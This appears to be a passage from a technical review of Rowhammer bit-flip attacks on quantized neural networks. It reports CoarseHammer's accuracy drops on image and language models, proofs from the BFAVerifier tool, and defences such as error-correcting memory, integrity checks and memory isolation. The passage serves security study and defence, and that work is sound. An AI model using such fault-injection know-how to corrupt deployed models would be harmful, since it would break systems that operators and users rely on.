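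The independence assumption probably makes the any-bit figures too high. In the module that Yao and colleagues mapped, more than 60% of the pages with a weak cell had at least two. If 600,000 weak cells were scattered at random over the module's million or so pages, the share would be about 26%. This clustering leaves fewer pages with any weak cell, which reduces the chance of hitting at least one target bit. Clustering matters less for exact bits, because each needs a weak cell at one particular position on its own page.

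CoarseHammer nevertheless worked on a real desktop computer. These are the results when the attacker used 16 frames with known weak cells:

| Model | Accuracy before | Average flips landed | Median accuracy after | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 2.7 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 11.7 | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 9.7 | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 3.9 | 52.8% | 50% |
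| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 2.8 | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Four language models | 56.5–63.3% | 64–67 | 25.0% | 25% |

For this attacker, integer quantization may even make a convolutional network easier to break. In the earlier example, nearly half the bits of an int32 bias were dangerous, whereas a float32 bias has only one top exponent bit among its 32 bits. But all ten models in the study were quantized, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work against float32 versions. Those versions would have weaknesses too, since Hong and colleagues damaged a float32 VGG16 in 62% of trials without choosing which bits to flip.

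Quantization makes less difference to language models in this respect. Their normalization weights remain floating-point numbers, so they are much the same target for bit flips as before.

### Proofs for small networks

Whatever memory they are stored in, integer weights make it possible to prove that certain flips cannot change a network's answer, because a flipped code can take only a few values, all within a known range. An 8-bit code has eight possible values after one flip, and 162 after one to four flips.

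Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that bit flips can't change a network's classification. It replaces one weight or bias with an interval containing every value the flips could produce, then calculates limits on how far the logits could move. If the correct class has the highest logit throughout those limits, the parameter is safe. If the limits are too loose to tell, the tool splits the interval and recalculates. For parameters still in doubt, it solves an exact optimization problem, which either proves they are safe or finds a harmful flip.

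The tool can also check all images within a small distance of a given one. The next table counts cases. Each case consists of a network, an image (or, for aircraft, a safety rule) and a maximum number of flipped bits.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit classifiers, 8-bit, one flip, exact images | 8,280–52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
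| Two larger digit classifiers, 4-bit and 8-bit, up to four flips, exact images | 109,700 and 129,900 | 240 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| The same two, including slightly altered images | 109,700 and 129,900 | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 8-bit, up to four flips | about 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues report that they verified the absence of bit-flip attacks in all their cases with small digit classifiers. This means that their tool reached a decision in every case, including those where it found a harmful flip. In the 120 cases above, it found a harmful single flip more often than it proved there was none. On average, at least 99.2% of the parameters in those networks were safe, but one unsafe parameter is enough for an attack.

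The two larger classifiers did much better, failing only once in 240 cases on exact images. The result covers 20 images per network, so it does not guarantee accuracy on other images.

All the proofs cover only flips in a single parameter. Covering two parameters at once would mean checking about 8.4 billion pairs in the network with 129,900 parameters, and DeepHammer typically changes more than two of them. The proofs also assume that biases have the same 4 or 8 bits as the weights and that the scale never changes, so they don't cover flips in int32 biases or in scales.

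Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of the parameters in their largest network, which had 6.1 million. A 7-billion-parameter language model has about 54,000 times as many parameters as the largest network they checked in full. For a small safety-critical network, their tool is still useful when the proof fails, because it lists the parameters that need protection. Zhang and colleagues leave floating-point networks to future work and argue that attackers can almost always break them anyway.

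### Error correction and integrity checks

Quantization limits the damage from a bit flip but doesn't detect or repair the flip. Error-correcting memory commonly stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data and can repair one flip in each group. In the float32 digit network, an error rate of 10^−5 causes about 65 flips. An average of only 0.026 groups per run would have two or more flips, so about 37 runs in 38 would have no damage. Error correction would therefore remove nearly all the random faults that make float32 look fragile at that rate.

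At 10^−3, about 250 groups would have more flips than the memory can repair, so a format that tolerates errors would be more valuable. Error correction doesn't rule out deliberate attacks either. Abumandour and colleagues note that researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits in error-correcting memory. UniCASE and *SANAI* (2026) both put check bits in the weights themselves, and *SANAI* uses keyed parity.

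An integrity check compares the stored model with a fingerprint of the original, and it detects changes only in the parts it covers. The HASHTAG method checks the layers that a gradient search would target. NeuroPots plants decoy weights for such a search to find and uses checksums to detect changes to them. CoarseHammer doesn't use a gradient search, so a model also needs checks on its biases, normalization weights and scales.

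A check on the model's answers can detect damage without correcting it. DeepDyve runs a smaller second model and repeats the calculation whenever the two disagree. After 20 CoarseHammer flips in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, but repeating the calculation with the same damaged weights didn't restore the correct answers. Range restriction can't restore them either, and it left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged. To recover, the program has to reload the damaged tensors from an intact copy.

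Keeping each program's data in physically separate memory would stop Rowhammer attacks by other programs, whatever format the weights use. Citadel, one system that does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average.
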